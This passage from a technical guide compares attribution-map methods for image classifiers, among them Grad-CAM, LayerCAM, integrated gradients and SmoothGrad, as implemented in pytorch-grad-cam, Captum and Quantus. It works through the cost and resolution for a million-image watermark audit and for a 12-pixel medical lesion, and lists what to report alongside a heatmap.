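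Other defaults in pytorch-grad-cam affect the result. If the user names no class, the library explains the highest-scoring one. It sets negative values to zero and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so a map with weak evidence can look as bright as one with strong evidence. If the user selects several layers, it averages their maps, whereas the original LayerCAM takes the maximum.

Captum (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) offers a broader range of methods, including input gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and occlusion, and can add SmoothGrad's averaging to most of them. It splits long calculations into smaller pieces to avoid running out of memory. In the 2020 paper, integrated gradients with 2,990 steps on VGG19 took 41.6 seconds on one GPU and 15.1 seconds on eight.

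Captum's Grad-CAM keeps negative values unless the user asks for the ReLU, so the two libraries' Grad-CAM maps can differ. By default, Captum's integrated gradients uses 50 steps and a baseline of zero, and its SmoothGrad wrapper draws only five noisy copies, with a standard deviation of 1. That noise level is a little over 20% of the full pixel range for images with the usual ImageNet normalisation, close to the recommended level, but 100% for pixels between 0 and 1, where the noise obscures the image. Captum has no method called HiResCAM, but summing its layer-level gradient times activation over channels gives the same map before the ReLU.

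Quantus evaluates maps that another program has made. It includes measures of faithfulness, localisation, robustness and complexity, as well as randomisation tests. Many of its measures have their own settings for taking absolute values and normalising the map. Users should set both explicitly, because either can change a method's rank.

### A decision procedure

1. Decide what question the map must answer. An attribution map suits the question of where the evidence for a class lies. To find out which predictions are likely to be wrong, start with the network's confidence. To locate objects, train a detector. To ask why the network chose one class over another, use the difference between their scores as the target.
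2. Measure the smallest relevant evidence in pixels, at the size at which the image enters the network, and divide by the width of a grid cell. Below 1, the map can only show which cell or cells the evidence falls in. Showing a shape takes about three cells across at the least. If the grid is too coarse, change the layer before changing the method. *XRelevanceCAM*, a study of microscope images taken inside the body, found that CAM methods performed similarly at late layers and differed most at early ones.
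3. Multiply the number of images by the method's cost in forward passes, and check that a batch fits in memory.
4. Decide whether evidence against the class matters. If it does, use integrated gradients, or Grad-CAM or HiResCAM without the final ReLU, and display positive and negative values in different colours. FullGrad, LayerCAM and the usual input-gradient map cannot show it.
5. Check the method on the network in use. Request a map for a different class, randomise the final layer, and cover the highlighted region to see whether the class score falls further than when an equally large region elsewhere is covered.

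### A million images on one GPU

Suppose a company wants to know whether its ResNet-50 classifier relies on backgrounds or watermarks. It has a million images, one GPU that classifies 1,000 images a second, and 10 hours to finish the job. The storage column assumes four bytes per value.

| Method | Time for a million images | Storage for the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM at conv5 | 17 minutes | 0.2 GB |
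| LayerCAM from conv2 | 30 minutes | 12.5 GB |
| Input gradient or FullGrad | 33 minutes | 201 GB |
| CAMERAS | 19 hours | 201 GB |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 28 hours | 201 GB |
| Integrated gradients, 200 steps | 4.6 days | 201 GB |
| Score-CAM at conv5 | 24 days | 0.2 GB |

The last four methods are too slow for the deadline. FullGrad is fast enough if the program sums channels before enlarging them, but its map depends too little on the class to show what supported a particular label. The plain input gradient doesn't show whether evidence counts for or against the label. LayerCAM is fast enough, but its 56×56 grid is finer than needed to locate a watermark or a patch of water.

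Grad-CAM at conv5 is the best first step. On ResNet-50, practitioners can use the original CAM, which needs no gradients and keeps negative values, and can check each map against the class score as they generate it. Calling `backward()` through the whole network would increase the time to about 50 minutes.

Looking at a million maps for five seconds each would take 58 days without a break, so the program should average the maps for each class and list the images with unusually strong evidence near the edges. It should do this before rescaling the maps, so that strong and weak evidence stay distinct. A watermark that always appears in the same corner would then show up as a bright cell in the class average, even if it is smaller than the cell.

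The company can run a slower method on a sample. Integrated gradients takes about 13 minutes on 2,000 suspicious images, and rerunning the network with the suspected watermark covered adds only one forward pass per image.

### A lesion 12 pixels wide

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether the same kind of network recognised a disease from a lesion 12 pixels wide or from a blood vessel beside it. There is only one image, so computation time hardly matters.

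| Where the method works | Width of a cell in pixels | Width of the lesion in cells |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 32 | 0.4 |
| conv4 | 16 | 0.75 |
| conv3 | 8 | 1.5 |
| CAMERAS, largest copy | about 6.6 | 1.8 |
| conv2 | 4 | 3 |
| Pixels | 1 | 12 |

A 12×12-pixel lesion fills 14% of a conv5 cell and, if placed at random, has a 57% chance of crossing a boundary between cells. When the map is enlarged, a single bright cell spreads over an area so large that the lesion would fill only about 3.5% of it. So at conv5, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM and Score-CAM cannot separate the lesion from the vessel, however good their weights are. Moving Grad-CAM to conv2 makes the grid fine enough, but using one weight per channel works badly there.

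FullGrad includes high-resolution layers but fails for the same reason as in the audit. CAMERAS might separate the two structures if they are far enough apart, but it cannot show the lesion's shape. The remaining options are integrated gradients and LayerCAM from conv2. Integrated gradients also shows evidence against the disease.

Neither map is sufficient evidence on its own, because most methods scored close to zero in Hesse and colleagues' test with patches 28 pixels wide, and this lesion is less than half that width. The doctor can test the network by replacing a 12×12 patch with texture from the surrounding tissue and recording the change in the class score. Moving the patch in steps of 4 pixels over a 64×64 area takes 196 forward passes, about half the computation of integrated gradients. If the score falls by 3 when the patch covers the lesion and by no more than 0.5 when it covers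 the vessel, the network almost certainly relied on the lesion. A small fall over the lesion would be harder to interpret, because a second lesion elsewhere could keep the score high.

If the original scan is sharper than the network's input, retraining at a higher resolution may be a better use of computation. At 896×896 pixels, the lesion would be 48 pixels wide and span 1.5 cells at conv5, but each image would take 16 times the computation. Another option is a classifier with a built-in explanation, such as the patch-based network for chest X-rays described in *MedicalPatchNet*. It scored 0.907 on average over 10 findings, against 0.908 for a conventional network. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it.

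### What to report with a map

A heatmap alone does not show how coarse the computation was or how strong the evidence is. The table lists the minimum details to report with it, with examples from the million-image audit.

| Detail | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Network and target layer | ResNet-50, conv5, 7×7 grid | Sets the smallest area the map can resolve |
| Class and output | Predicted class, score before the softmax | Probabilities also depend on the other classes |
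| Normalisation | Signs kept, one colour scale for all images, bilinear enlargement | Rescaling each map separately hides weak evidence |
| Pass count | One forward pass; no noisy copies or baseline | Shows the cost and lets others repeat the calculation |
| Checks | Class changed, final layer randomised, region covered, with the number of images for each | Shows whether the map depends on this network |

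A report that uses integrated gradients should also state the baseline, the number of steps, and the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in the class score. A report that uses SmoothGrad should also state the noise level.

How researchers select images matters as much as the settings. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and found that 93% focused fully or partly on the lungs or chest. All 100 came from correctly classified X-rays, so the review did not test whether the maps would reveal a mistake. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* is a better model for reporting. It checks all 47 test patients instead of three chosen examples, and compares the share of attribution inside each lesion with the share of the image that the lesion fills. This comparison is needed because having 20% of the attribution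 inside the lesion is no better than chance if the lesion fills a fifth of the image, but 20 times chance if it fills a hundredth.
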